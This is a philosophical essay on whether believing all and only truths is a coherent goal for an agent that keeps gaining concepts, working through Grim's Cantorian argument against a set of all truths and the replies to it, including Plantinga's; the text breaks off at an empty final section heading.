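# Whether "believe all truths" is a well-defined objective for an agent that keeps gaining new propositions

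## What it means to aim at all truths

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, the goal of believing all truths and no falsehoods is familiar as a rule for believers, a description of an all-knowing mind, and a standard for scoring opinions. Nobody supposes that a human could reach it. A separate question is whether the goal is well defined, particularly for an agent (anything that holds and revises beliefs) that keeps gaining new things to be right or wrong about.

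Suppose someone tells a weather observer to learn everything that is true. She starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether it is raining, whether it is windy and whether it is cold. Then she gets a barometer and learns the concept of air pressure. Now she can ask whether the pressure is falling, along with many compound questions, such as whether it is raining while the pressure falls. She had no views on these questions before, true or false, because she could not frame them. When she later learns about humidity, the same thing happens again. It is hard to say when, if ever, she will have carried out the instruction.

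Some epistemologists describe our aim as maximising truth. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* gives several examples. Alston (1982) described our basic cognitive aim as getting "as much truth as possible" while avoiding false beliefs, Goldman (1980) used nearly the same words, and Pritchard (2014) wrote that "we want to maximise truth". The similar slogan that belief aims at truth is a claim about what a belief is. It means that a false belief is defective in a way that a false imagining is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* distinguishes this feature of belief from the goal of believing truths and not falsehoods, which a person may or may not have. Someone could accept the slogan and still have no wish to learn how many blades of grass grow in the park.

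### Propositions, sets and power sets

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person believes or disbelieves. "It is raining" and "Il pleut", spoken at the same place and time, express the same proposition. A truth is a true proposition. An agent's proposition space consists of the propositions the agent can represent at a given time.

A set is a collection taken as a single object, and its members alone settle which set it is; their order makes no difference. One set is a subset of another if everything in the former is also in the latter. By that definition every set is a subset of itself, and the empty set, which has no members, is a subset of every set. The power set of a set is the set of all its subsets. Take the set {rain, wind, cold}. Its subsets are:

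- { }
- {rain}, {wind}, {cold}
- {rain, wind}, {rain, cold}, {wind, cold}
- {rain, wind, cold}

A set with three members has eight subsets, because each member is either in or out of a given subset, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, a set with *n* members has 2ⁿ subsets.

Power sets also show how fast the observer's task grows. Her three yes-or-no matters allow eight possible states of the weather. In a common model in logic, a proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "it is raining" is the set of the four rainy states. Her propositions are then the 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the eight states. Half of them, 128, contain the actual state and so are true. The barometer doubles the states to sixteen, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 propositions and 32,768 truths. The model is coarse-grained, meaning it treats propositions as identical if they are true in exactly the same situations. There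 would be even more propositions on a fine-grained view, which allows such propositions to differ.

### Three ways to write the objective

An objective over all truths is any goal or score that quantifies over, or sums across, every true proposition. As a norm, the objective is that an agent ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as "For any S, p: S ought to (believe that p) iff p", where S is any believer. Without the "only if" half, the norm would just require believing all truths, which an agent could do by believing every proposition, true or false.

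The norm applies to one proposition at a time, and its verdict depends on whether that proposition is true or false. Its wording never mentions the truths as a collection, so on its face it needs only that "any proposition" make sense. Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, discusses a weaker norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. This norm applies to the beliefs someone has and, by itself, doesn't require anyone to acquire more.

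In 2007, Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi raised two well-known objections to the "ought" version. It requires belief in every trivial truth, and it requires some beliefs that nobody could truly hold. Their example of the second problem is "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining", which can be true, but its second half becomes false as soon as someone believes it. These objections count against the norm as advice, but they do little to show that it is meaningless, since one has to understand the norm to see that it requires these beliefs.

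*Should You Believe the Truth?* raises a related question about what the norm means, namely which truths it covers. Suppose it is windy and the observer does not believe it. Then "it is windy and I don't believe it" is true. If she ought to believe the truths as they now stand, she ought to believe both that sentence and "it is windy", and she would then have a false belief about herself. Suppose instead that the norm requires her only to be in some situation where she believes all and only the truths of that situation. She would satisfy it equally well if the day were calm and she knew everything, so the norm no longer tells her to believe that it is windy.

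A compromise keeps the rest of the facts as they are and changes only what the agent's omniscience would force to change. On a day without snow, the sentence "either I am omniscient or it is snowing" is false, so the compromise keeps it false. But the agent's omniscience would make it true, so no situation meets both conditions.

This trouble arises even for an agent with a handful of simple propositions, provided that the agent can also think about its own beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the number of truths. One could try to avoid it by excluding propositions about the agent's own beliefs. According to the paper, these are hard to separate from other propositions, because whether a person is generous or secretive, for example, depends partly on what that person believes. That seems right about people. For the observer's eight states of the weather, the separation is easy, but the rest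 of the problem remains.

As a target state, "believe all truths" describes an agent with no truths left to acquire. On the standard definition of omniscience, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, S knows *p* for every true proposition *p*. *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience* (Grim 1983) points out that a being could meet this definition and still hold false beliefs, though its beliefs would then contradict each other. Requiring instead that the being believe *p* if and only if *p* is true rules out false beliefs, but allows a being whose true beliefs all came from rumour or luck. Grim's preferred definition therefore requires the being to believe all and only truths, and to know everything it believes.

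The version with "believes" is the relevant one for an objective about belief, and it describes perfect compliance with the norm. The norm and this target state still make different demands on the domain. Someone can apply the norm case by case without supposing that compliance could ever be complete, whereas the target state has every truth believed together. It is then natural to speak of the agent's beliefs as one set, as Grim does in the same paper when he calls the complete set of an omniscient being's beliefs "set B". Grim later argued that there is no set of all truths, and he and Alvin Plantinga disagreed about whether "every truth" commits anyone to such a set.

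The score asks for most. It measures an agent's opinions by adding up their accuracy, where accuracy is how close a degree of belief comes to 1 for a true proposition and to 0 for a false one. Summed over truths, with a weight *w* for the importance of each proposition and *a* for the accuracy of the agent's opinion about it, the total is

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

with one term for every truth. If the observer is 90 per cent sure of the rain and 60 per cent sure of the wind, both truly, and rain carries double weight, then on the simplest measure, which takes the degree of belief itself as the accuracy, those two truths contribute 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4. A sum over truths alone needs some guard against credulity, since an agent certain of every proposition and of its negation would get full marks. Scores in the literature usually count falsehoods too. The Stanford Encyclopedia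 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one for plain belief, without degrees, in which a true belief earns *R* and a false one costs *W*, so that two truths and a falsehood come to 2*R* − *W*. The values can vary by subject. In its illustration a true belief about the fundamental theory of physics earns 10 and one about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park earns 1.

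Such a sum is meaningful only if it has a definite set of terms, a weight for each term, and a total. The literature mostly meets these conditions by restricting the sum to the agent's "agenda", the set of propositions on which the agent has opinions, and usually assumes that this set is finite. The result is a score over part or all of a proposition space, which is much more modest than a score over all truths.

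Even a finite sum depends on what counts as one truth. Treanor compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a tourist pamphlet of 37 sentences about a ruined Scottish castle. The encyclopedia contains more truth, but not because it contains more true sentences, since an editor could print the whole of it as one sentence and it would still contain more truth than the pamphlet. One truth can also be split into several. "Francis is a bachelor" looks like one truth, and "Francis is adult, male and unmarried" looks like three. Treanor considers whether some bottom level of simple truths could supply the proper unit, and rejects the idea as wildly speculative. Weights can fix a particular case by giving three small truths the value of one large one, but then the result depends mostly on the weights rather than the count.

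### Three senses of "well defined"

Calling an objective "well defined" may mean any of three things. The first is that its meaning is clear, so that its statement settles what it requires. The second is that it ranks every pair of outcomes, so that either one is better or the two are equally good. The third is that it has a best outcome, one that no other outcome beats.

An objective must have a clear meaning before it can rank outcomes or have a best one, but it can do either without the other. "Write down a whole number, the larger the better" is clear and ranks every pair of answers, but it has no best answer. The same is true for a learner who earns a point for each true belief and has an endless supply of truths and room for any finite number of beliefs. The reverse can happen with the observer who, before the barometer was introduced, had 128 truths to believe. Suppose she knows only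 that it is raining, a colleague knows only that it is cold, and each also knows what follows from that. The target state has a clear meaning for both, and the best outcome is to believe all 128 truths and nothing false, but it doesn't rank the two observers. They remain unranked even if we add the rule that an agent does better by keeping all its truths and gaining more, because each knows something the other doesn't. A score would rank them, but someone would have to supply the weights.

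*Epistemic Consequentialism*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on theories that judge beliefs by the good they lead to or contain, sets out three steps: stating what is valuable for its own sake, ranking the options by how well they serve it, and using the ranking to determine what is right. It illustrates the last step with the ethical rule that an act is right if and only if it ranks at least as high as every alternative. If every option has a better alternative, no option is right under this rule, although the ranking may be flawless and usable for comparing any two options.

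### Two kinds of growth

In the observer's story, her own proposition space grows. A different claim is that no collection of truths contains every truth. This would hold at a single moment, even if nobody learned anything.

Whether an agent's proposition space grows is independent of whether all truths form a single totality. In a closed toy world, the observer's sixteen states could be all the states there are, and the 65,536 propositions all the propositions. She may still take years to acquire the four concepts, and her space will grow during that time even though the totality was complete from the start. Conversely, truths in general might not form a totality, yet an agent that only ever has three concepts would still have a fixed space of 256 propositions.

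Endless growth in the number of truths does not show that they form no totality. Once the observer believes that it is raining, there is a further truth, that she believes it, and on a fine-grained view another, that she believes that she believes it. This series has no last member, but neither do the whole numbers, which have the same structure and which standard mathematics treats as one set. To show that truths form no totality, one needs an argument that every collection of truths, even an infinite one, leaves out some truth.

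Gaining new propositions is different from a change in which propositions are true. When the rain stops, some of the observer's truths become false and other propositions become true, but the space she had before the barometer still contains 128 truths.

Her own kind of growth is enough to show that the objective is ambiguous. Suppose that on the morning the barometer arrives, she believes all 128 truths in her old space, believes nothing false, and draws every logical consequence of her beliefs. She doesn't change her mind about anything, but she has no idea whether the pressure is falling. Two of the sixteen states therefore remain open for her, and she believes exactly half of the truths she can now represent (16,384 of 32,768). If the objective covers only the propositions she can represent, she met it yesterday and fails it today because she gained a concept. If it also covers truths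 she can't represent, she was already failing it yesterday, since the pressure was either falling or not falling before she had the concept.

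## The argument that there is no set of all truths

If the weather observer's objective covers every truth, including those for which she has no concepts, a single collection of all truths would help define it. She would aim to match her beliefs to that collection, and her score could have one term for each member. In 1984 the philosopher Patrick Grim published a short argument that there can be no set of all truths. It depends on a theorem about the sizes of sets that Georg Cantor proved in the late nineteenth century.

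### Cantor's theorem

According to Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members. This is easy to see for finite sets, since a set with *n* members has 2ⁿ subsets, and 2ⁿ is always larger than *n*. For infinite sets, "more" needs a definition. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over on either side. Cantor proved that no such pairing exists between a set's members and its subsets, even when the set is infinite. The infinite case is less obvious because an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself. For example, pairing each whole number *n* with 2*n* matches the whole numbers with the even numbers, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers.

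Take any set *T*, and any function *f* that assigns a subset of *T* to each member of *T*. A member *t* may or may not belong to the subset *f*(*t*) that *f* assigns to it. Let *D* be the set of all the members that do not:

*D* = {*t* ∈ *T* : *t* ∉ *f*(*t*)}

Here ∈ means "is a member of" and ∉ means "is not a member of". *D* is a subset of *T*. Suppose *f* assigns *D* to some member *d* of *T*, so that *f*(*d*) = *D*, and consider whether *d* belongs to *D*.

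- If *d* belongs to *D*, then by the definition of *D* it does not belong to *f*(*d*). But *f*(*d*) is *D*, so *d* does not belong to *D*.
- If *d* does not belong to *D*, then it does not belong to *f*(*d*), and this is the condition for belonging to *D*. So *d* belongs to *D*.

Both cases end in contradiction, so *f* does not assign *D* to any member of *T*. Since *f* could have been any function from *T* to its subsets, every such function misses at least one subset. *T* also has at least as many subsets as members, because each member *t* has its own subset {*t*}.

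Here is the construction for the set {rain, wind, cold}, with one arbitrary choice of *f*:

| Subset | Contains rain? | Contains wind? | Contains cold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(rain) = {rain, wind} | **yes** | yes | no |
| *f*(wind) = {cold} | no | **no** | yes |
| *f*(cold) = { } | no | no | **no** |
| *D* = {wind, cold} | no | yes | yes |

The bold entries run down the diagonal, which is why this kind of proof is called a "diagonal argument". *D* reverses each bold entry, so it differs from *f*(rain) on rain, *f*(wind) on wind and *f*(cold) on cold. With three members, counting would have given the same result, but the proof doesn't depend on the size of *T*, so it works equally well for an infinite set.

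### From subsets to truths

Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, restates his argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it has these steps:

1. Suppose there is a set *T* of all truths.
2. *T* has a power set, which contains every subset of *T*.
3. Choose any truth *t*₁. For each subset *S* of *T*, there is a truth about whether *t*₁ belongs to *S*: either that it does or that it doesn't.
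4. Different subsets give different truths.
5. There are therefore at least as many truths as subsets of *T*.
6. By Cantor's theorem, *T* has more subsets than members.
7. There are therefore more truths than members of *T*, so *T* leaves some truth out.

This contradicts the supposition that *T* contained all truths. Grim leaves the fourth step, here called the distinctness premise, unstated, though he needs it to get from the third to the fifth. He adds that the choice of *t*₁ doesn't affect the argument, and that there are many other ways to find a truth for each subset.

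Suppose someone claims that there are only three truths: that it is raining, that it is windy and that it is cold. These three have eight subsets, and for each subset there is a membership truth about whether "it is raining" belongs to it. Four are like "'it is raining' is a member of {rain, cold}", and four are like "'it is raining' is not a member of {wind}". A list of three truths can include at most three of these eight, so at least five are missing. (In fact all eight are missing, since the list contains only truths about the weather.) If the eight are added, the list has eleven truths and 2,048 subsets, so at least 2,037 membership truths are missing from the longer list.

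Grim's argument is meant to rule out even an infinite set of all truths, on the grounds that such a set would still have more subsets than members. Showing that there are infinitely many truths would not be enough, since infinitely many truths could still form a set.

Narrowing the subject does not always help. Grim considers metamathematical truths, which are truths about mathematical systems. If truths about which sets of metamathematical truths have which members are themselves metamathematical, the same argument shows that there is no set of all metamathematical truths. Lampert and Waldrop go further in *Grim Variations*, applying the argument to self-identities, which are truths that something is identical to itself, such as 2 = 2. For every set of self-identities there is another self-identity, that this set is identical to itself, so there is no set of all self-identities. The argument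 does not apply to the observer's weather truths, because a truth about a set of weather truths is not about the weather.

The argument also applies to an agent's knowledge of itself. Grim reports a suggestion from J. H. Sobel about a being that is far from omniscient but knows, for each set of propositions it knows, that the set contains only things it knows. If it knows three propositions, they form eight sets, so it must know eight propositions about those sets. But eight propositions form 256 sets, so it must know at least 256 propositions, and so on. By Cantor's theorem, any set has more subsets than members, so the same problem arises even if the being knows infinitely many things.

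Grim argued against omniscience by reasoning that what an omniscient being knew would constitute a set of all truths, so no such being could exist. He offered this as an argument worth considering, not as a proof. In an exchange published in 1993, Plantinga and Grim debated whether such a set is needed. Grim's 1988 paper also discusses formal systems that learn by trial and error, but he does not apply the argument about sets to them or to accuracy scores, so extending it to either is an inference. A score that sums one term for every truth needs a set of terms in any ordinary mathematical treatment, and if Grim is right, there isn't one. The argument does not affect the agent's current proposition space, because nobody claims that this space contains every truth.

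### Doing without the power set

One way to keep the set of all truths is to deny that it has a power set. This proposal came out of a dispute about possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, which *Mundos posibles y paradojas* (Badía 2013) recounts. Robert Adams had defined a world as a set that contains either each proposition or its negation, and whose members could all be true together. On that definition, the actual world is the set of all truths. In 1985 Selmer Bringsjord used Cantor's theorem to argue that there are no such sets. Menzel replied the next year, in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds*, that the definition could survive, but only if its defenders gave up the power set axiom of standard set theory, which says that every set has a power set. In 1989 Bringsjord recommended the same remedy against Grim.

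Without the axiom, the second step of Grim's argument fails. A finite set would still have a power set, since one can list its subsets, but nothing would guarantee one for an infinite set such as *T*. Grim (1986) objects in *On Sets and Worlds* that anyone who drops the axiom will need special assumptions to get back commonly used infinite sets, such as the set of real numbers.

He also argues that the sacrifice would not work. His replacement argument uses the axiom of separation, a restricted form of comprehension (the principle that every condition determines a set). Separation says that for any set and any condition, there is a set of exactly those members that meet the condition. A set *T* of all truths would therefore have a subset *C* containing all the truths about sets of truths. Take any function *f* that matches each truth *x* in *T* with a different truth *f*(*x*) in *C*. Let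 *c* be the set of every truth *x* that does not belong to the set that *f*(*x*) is about. *C* contains some truth about *c*, but according to Grim, *f* cannot match anything with it, for the same reason that Cantor's function could not reach *D*. *C* would then be larger than *T*, although it is only part of *T*. Grim recalls in *On Omniscience and a 'Set of All Truths'* that he gave Bringsjord the same reply in 1990.

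This version has a gap. When one truth is about several sets, Grim uses their union, the set of all their members. Suppose *f* matches *x* with a truth about both *c* and another set, and that *x* belongs to the other set. Then *x* belongs to the union, so it does not belong to *c*, and *f* can match *x* with a truth about *c* without contradiction.

Menzel returned to the dispute in 2012. His abstract, on PhilArchive, concedes that Grim was right about the power set axiom but calls the argument he gave "deeply flawed". As Badía reports it, Menzel's complaint was that the argument either relied on the axiom without saying so or needed much more set theory than the dispute had used so far. Menzel supplied a sound replacement by adapting an argument of Bertrand Russell's against a set of all propositions. Lampert and Waldrop give the same proof. It starts from three suppositions:

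- There is a set *T* of all truths.
- Each subset *S* of *T* has a corresponding truth *p*ₛ, such as the truth that every member of *S* is true.
- Different subsets have different corresponding truths.

Some of these corresponding truths may belong to their own subsets and others may not. By separation, there is a set *R* of the ones that do not:

*R* = {*x* ∈ *T* : for some subset *S* of *T*, *x* = *p*ₛ and *x* ∉ *S*}

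*R* is a subset of *T*, so it has a corresponding truth, *p*ᵣ. If *p*ᵣ did not belong to *R*, it would be a truth that does not belong to its corresponding subset, and so it would belong to *R*. Therefore *p*ᵣ belongs to *R*. But every truth in *R* corresponds to some subset that does not contain it, so *p*ᵣ corresponds to some such subset *S*. *S* cannot be *R*, because *R* contains *p*ᵣ. Two different subsets therefore share one truth, which contradicts the last of the three suppositions.

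We can use the same method to find a truth missing from a short list. Suppose the list contains "it is raining", "it is windy" and the truth *a*, that every member of {rain, wind} is true. Only *a* corresponds to a subset of the list, and it does not belong to that subset, so *R* is {*a*}. The truth that corresponds to *R* is that every member of {*a*} is true. If different subsets correspond to different truths, this truth is not on the list.

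The proof never collects all the subsets of *T* into a further set, so dropping the power set axiom does not block it. Someone who wants to keep the set *T* could restrict separation instead. Grim discusses a system of this kind, W. V. Quine's New Foundations, in which the usual proof of Cantor's theorem does not go through in full. But the system does not guarantee mathematical induction for every condition. (Induction is the rule that whatever holds of 0, and passes from each whole number to the next, holds of them all.) Another option would be to use a language that cannot describe sets of truths, but Grim points out that there clearly are truths about such sets, whether or not a given language can express them.

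### Beall's count of the truths

Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, rejects the distinctness premise without changing set theory. He appeals to the coarse-grained view of propositions, which he associates with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In Beall's version, a proposition is a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world, and for most purposes it can be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true.

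Suppose there are just three possible worlds, one sunny, one rainy and one snowy, and that the rainy one is actual. Three worlds have eight subsets, so there are eight propositions. Four of them contain the rainy world and are therefore true:

- {rainy}: it is raining.
- {rainy, sunny}: it is not snowing.
- {rainy, snowy}: it is not sunny.
- {rainy, sunny, snowy}: the proposition that is true whatever the weather.

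The set *T* of all truths has these four members, so it has sixteen subsets. By Grim's reasoning, each subset has a different membership truth, and at least twelve of the sixteen are missing from *T*. But a set has the same members in every world, so whether "it is raining" belongs to a particular set does not depend on the weather. Each of the sixteen membership truths therefore holds in all three worlds, and on the coarse-grained view they are all the same proposition, which is already in *T*. On Beall's account, Grim's mistake was to count this one truth as sixteen. Cantor's theorem still holds, since *T* has more subsets than members.

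Grim tried to support his premise with contingent truths, which hold in some worlds and not in others. For each subset *S*, he joins "it is raining" to the truth about whether "it is raining" belongs to *S*. The conjunction is contingent because it would be false if it weren't raining. Beall replies that the truth about membership is necessary, and adding a necessary truth to a contingent one doesn't change the worlds in which it holds. All sixteen conjunctions hold only in the rainy world, so each is just the proposition that it is raining.

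Lampert and Waldrop's choice, the truth that every member of *S* is true, does slightly better in the three-world example because it yields all four truths instead of only one. But many different subsets still give the same truth. Ten of the sixteen subsets give the proposition that it is raining, and each of the other three truths comes from two subsets. For instance, {not snowing, not sunny} gives the same truth as {raining}, because if it is neither snowing nor sunny, it must be raining.

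Beall admits that many philosophers find the view hard to accept, because it allows only one necessary truth. If believing that 2 + 2 = 4 means believing that truth, then anyone who believes it also believes every theorem of mathematics. A mathematician who proves a conjecture after ten years would gain no new true belief, and pure mathematics would contribute only one term to the score, which almost everyone would already have. A defender of the view would have to describe the mathematician's achievement in some other way, perhaps as discovering that a particular sentence expresses the necessary truth.

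Beall's reply also doesn't show, on its own, that a set of all truths exists. If the possible worlds form a set, then the propositions are its subsets, and standard set theory guarantees a set of all the truths, which are the subsets that contain the actual world. But the worlds might not form a set. Grim mentions an argument by Martin Davies, similar to Cantor's, that they don't, and says that it depends on difficult assumptions about which propositions a mind can conceive. David Kaplan raised a related problem about worlds and thinking.

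### Kaplan's paradox

To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind, whether or not one believes it. It seems possible that the only proposition anyone entertains is that it is raining. The same seems true of the proposition that it is windy, and one might suppose that it is true of every proposition. Each proposition would then need its own possible world, because two different propositions can't each be the only one entertained in the same world. So there would be at least as many worlds as propositions. But if every set of worlds is a proposition, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more propositions than worlds.

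In the example with three worlds and eight propositions, at most three propositions can each be the only one anyone entertains in some world, so at least five cannot. Adding worlds increases the shortfall, since ten worlds would give 1,024 propositions.

The blogger krishang, in *Limits of Logic #3*, copies an exercise from a textbook by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that states the problem in terms of belief. A world "singles out" a proposition if that proposition is the only one anyone believes there. The exercise assumes that for any set of worlds some proposition is true in exactly those worlds, and that no world singles out more than one proposition. It follows that there is at least one proposition that no world singles out. The diagonal method identifies one such proposition, which is true in exactly those worlds that single out a proposition that is false there. If some world singled it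 out, it would be true in that world if and only if it was false there. This contradiction resembles the Liar ("this sentence is false"), and *Possible worlds semantics and the liar*, a 2003 paper, restates Kaplan's argument as a version of that paradox.

A defender of the coarse-grained view can accept that some propositions are never the only one entertained in a world. Most sets of worlds follow no pattern that a mind could grasp, so it would be unsurprising if nobody could entertain the corresponding propositions at all. But this does not explain the case just described, where a reader can understand the proposition from a single sentence. The defender has to say that people can entertain it only in worlds where somebody also entertains another proposition, which is odd but perhaps not absurd. Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014), in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, attribute the problem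 to Kaplan's central premise and conclude that there is no genuine paradox.

Distinguishing propositions more finely does not automatically remove the problem. One way to draw finer distinctions is to add impossible worlds, such as worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, so that different mathematical truths hold in different collections of worlds. Takashi Yagisawa showed that a version of Kaplan's paradox returns for such propositions. *The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox* (2024) recommends replacing worlds with truthmakers, the parts of reality that make a proposition true.

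Kaplan's paradox challenges Beall's reply because truths about thinking are contingent, whereas truths about set membership are not. For each set of truths, either someone is thinking about that set or nobody is. If people could think about any one of these sets without thinking about any other, then "someone is thinking about *S*" would hold in different worlds for different choices of *S*, and the distinctness premise could be true even on the coarse-grained view. In the three-world example there are sixteen sets of truths but only eight propositions, so Beall would have to say that there are two different sets of truths such that nobody could think about one unless someone thought about the other. The paradox is still not a direct objection to the goal of believing all truths, because it does not identify any truth that an agent could not believe along with others.

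### The premise about propositions

Apart from separation, Grim's argument assumes only that there is some way to assign a truth to every set of truths so that no two sets get the same one. He can use membership truths, self-identities or any others, and one assignment that works is enough. Someone who believes in a set of all truths has to hold that every assignment gives the same truth to at least two sets.

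The premise does not require a separate proposition for every sentence. A philosopher could hold that "it is raining and windy" and "it is windy and raining" express one proposition and still accept that a truth about one set differs from a truth about another. Grim says that the argument would be the same for facts, so it does not depend on truths being pieces of language either.

The best reason to accept the premise is that a person can believe one membership truth without believing another. The observer may be sure that "it is raining" is a member of {rain, wind} and have no opinion about whether it is a member of some enormous set that a colleague has described in a roundabout way. If the two membership truths were the same proposition, she would both believe it and have no opinion about it. Coarse-grained theorists can redescribe such cases, but an objective meant to reward learning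 has to treat these truths as different, or it cannot reward her for working out the second one. This favours a fine-grained view of propositions, though not an unlimited one, since very fine-grained views lead to a contradiction of their own, the Russell–Myhill paradox.

On the coarse-grained view, if the worlds form a set, there is a single strongest truth, which holds only in the actual world. Every other truth follows from it, so the observer could reach her target by believing it and its consequences. If propositions are instead fine-grained enough for Grim's premise, no set contains all the truths she is supposed to believe.

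## Speaking of all truths without a set

People seem able to make claims about every truth without collecting the truths into anything. Examples include "Every proposition is either true or not true" and the norm that an agent ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true, neither of which mentions a set. In their edited correspondence, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993), Plantinga and Grim debate whether such claims need a set anyway. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, is inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but asks why that should be a problem for a being who knows every truth. Grim replies that sets are hard to avoid here, and later that the problem would remain without them.

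### What "every" requires

Logicians usually explain quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", in terms of a domain, which is the set of things the quantifier ranges over. On this account, "every proposition is true or not true" needs a set of all propositions as its domain, and Grim's argument would rule out that set just as it rules out a set of all truths. Grim says we have no other kind of semantics for quantifiers. He allows that someone might develop a radically different one, but thinks a defender of omniscience has to actually produce it.

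Plantinga answers that the set-based account can't explain what "every" means, because the account itself uses the word in the phrase "every member of the domain". He also thinks it gets the meaning wrong. Suppose there are only three dogs, Rex, Fido and Bess, and all are good-natured. The account treats "all dogs are good-natured" as equivalent to the claim that Rex, Fido and Bess are good-natured. But if there had also been a bad-tempered fourth dog, the general claim would have been false even though the claim about the other three would still have been true. Grim suspected that existing work on possible worlds could handle this example, but he agreed that Plantinga had raised an important question about what a formal semantics can be expected to do.

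Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Cartwright. Talking about the cookies in a jar requires the cookies, but not a further object that has them as members. Lembke adds that if quantifiers did need sets, "nothing exists" would not even be false, and "all existing things exist" would not be true, because standard set theory has no set of everything. Grim had already conceded to Plantinga that his own argument would rule out general laws of logic.

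Set theory gives Plantinga some support. Catterson (2023) observes in *Truth without truths* that mathematicians prove claims about every set even though, in the standard theory, no set contains every set. They could hardly do this if "every" only made sense when some set contained all the things in question. So the mere lack of a set of all truths doesn't seem to make "every truth" meaningless.

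### The argument with properties

Plantinga had suggested that talk of every truth might at most require a property that all truths, and only truths, have. Grim responded with a version of his argument that uses properties instead of sets. Let *T* be any property that someone proposes for this role, and call the things that have it *t*'s. Now consider all the properties that apply to at least one *t*, together with one property that applies to nothing. Let *g* be any way of pairing each *t* with one of these properties, so that no two *t*'s get the same one. The diagonal property is

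*D*: the property of being a *t* to which *g*(*t*) does not apply.

As in the proof of Cantor's theorem, *g* cannot pair *D* with any *t*, because *D* would then apply to that *t* if and only if it didn't. So there are more of these properties than there are *t*'s. Each property has a distinct truth about it, such as the truth that it is a property. So there are also more truths than *t*'s, and *T* does not apply to every truth.

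For a small example, suppose *T* applies only to the weather observer's three truths, and *g* pairs them with properties like this:

| Truth | Property that *g* assigns | Does it apply to that truth? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | being about water | yes |
| It is windy | being about temperature | no |
| It is cold | being about moving air | no |

*D* then applies to the truths about wind and cold, but not to the truth about rain. Each of the three assigned properties applies to only one of the truths, so none of them matches *D*.

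Plantinga objected that pairings and comparisons of size are themselves ideas from set theory. Grim replied that relations are enough to define them. A relation pairs the *t*'s one-to-one with properties if each *t* bears it to exactly one of the properties and no two *t*'s bear it to the same one. There are more properties than *t*'s if some relation does this, but every such relation leaves out at least one property. Plantinga accepted these definitions, so he could not answer Grim just by avoiding the word "set" and had to find a premise to reject.

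### Whether the diagonal property exists

Plantinga chose to question the premise that *D* exists. That premise depends on the general principle that if *f* pairs the things that have some property *A* with properties, then some property belongs to exactly those things *x* that have *A* and lack *f*(*x*). To cast doubt on this principle, he supposed that some property belongs to everything, as the property of not being a married bachelor seems to. That property belongs to all properties, including itself. If *f* pairs every property with itself, the principle yields the property of not applying to itself, which applies to itself if and only if it doesn't.

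This shows that we can't keep both the principle and properties that belong to everything, but it doesn't show which to give up. Grim would give up the universal properties. In his own version, *D* also looks much less suspicious than Plantinga's example. We start with some truths and a property assigned to each, and some of the truths lack their assigned property. Being one of the truths that lack it certainly sounds like a property.

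Grim also complained that the denial was unprincipled. Many important results in mathematics, including Cantor's theorem and Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, use diagonal constructions. Plantinga did not want to reject them all, so he needed a rule for deciding which diagonal properties exist. Grim doubted that anyone would find one, and expected that any proposed rule would have a counterexample built from its own terms.

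He added what he called a strengthened argument. If *D* isn't a property, it must be something else, perhaps a condition or a specification. We can then repeat the argument with conditions in place of properties. There are more conditions than *t*'s, and each condition has its own truth, so *T* again leaves some truths out.

How well this works depends on what a condition is. A language with a finite alphabet has no more expressions than there are whole numbers, so if conditions are expressions in such a language, there could easily be as many *t*'s as conditions. For any pairing we can describe between *t*'s and conditions, we can also describe a condition it leaves out, but a pairing we can't describe might include them all. To be sure that the conditions outnumber the *t*'s, Grim needs conditions that nobody could write down, and Plantinga could doubt those for the same reasons he doubted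 *D*.

Plantinga denied that his choice was arbitrary. He said that when several propositions lead to a contradiction by faultless steps, we should give up the one with the least intuitive support. He found it far more obvious that some propositions concern all propositions than that *D* exists. He admitted that giving up *D* had a drawback, and both men described their disagreement as a clash of intuitions. But Grim thought more was at stake than one awkward property. He argued that if we have some things, we also have any selection of them, and there must be some truth about the things selected. Someone who rejects the diagonal has to reject one of these much simpler principles.

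Plantinga's rule seems reasonable as a response to one paradox. Set theorists faced a similar choice when they gave up the principle that every condition determines a set, but they replaced it with axioms specifying which sets exist. Plantinga offers no comparable axioms for properties. Kment's more recent *Russell-Myhill and Grounding* may supply part of what is missing. Kment argues that, in the related paradox for very fine-grained propositions, assumptions about grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds, give independent reasons to reject the principles that generate the contradiction. That would answer the charge of arbitrariness for the cases it covers, though Kment leaves the extension to every version of the paradox for future work.

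Grim thought that a restriction on properties that allowed a universal property would also give set theorists a set of all sets. Some set theories have such a set. Lembke cites a survey by M. Randall Holmes, according to which a universal set is impossible only if we also accept Zermelo's axiom of separation. Quine's New Foundations, which restricts separation, has one. Grim (2000), in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, rejects the corresponding move for truths. In New Foundations, the things satisfying certain conditions don't form a set, but they still exist and still satisfy the conditions. To block the argument about truths in the same way, we would have to say that there is no truth about precisely those things, and Grim thinks this violates our basic concept of truth. This is a serious drawback, but the alternative is to give up laws of logic that cover all propositions, so it isn't obvious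 that Grim's choice is better.

### An argument that undermines its own conclusion

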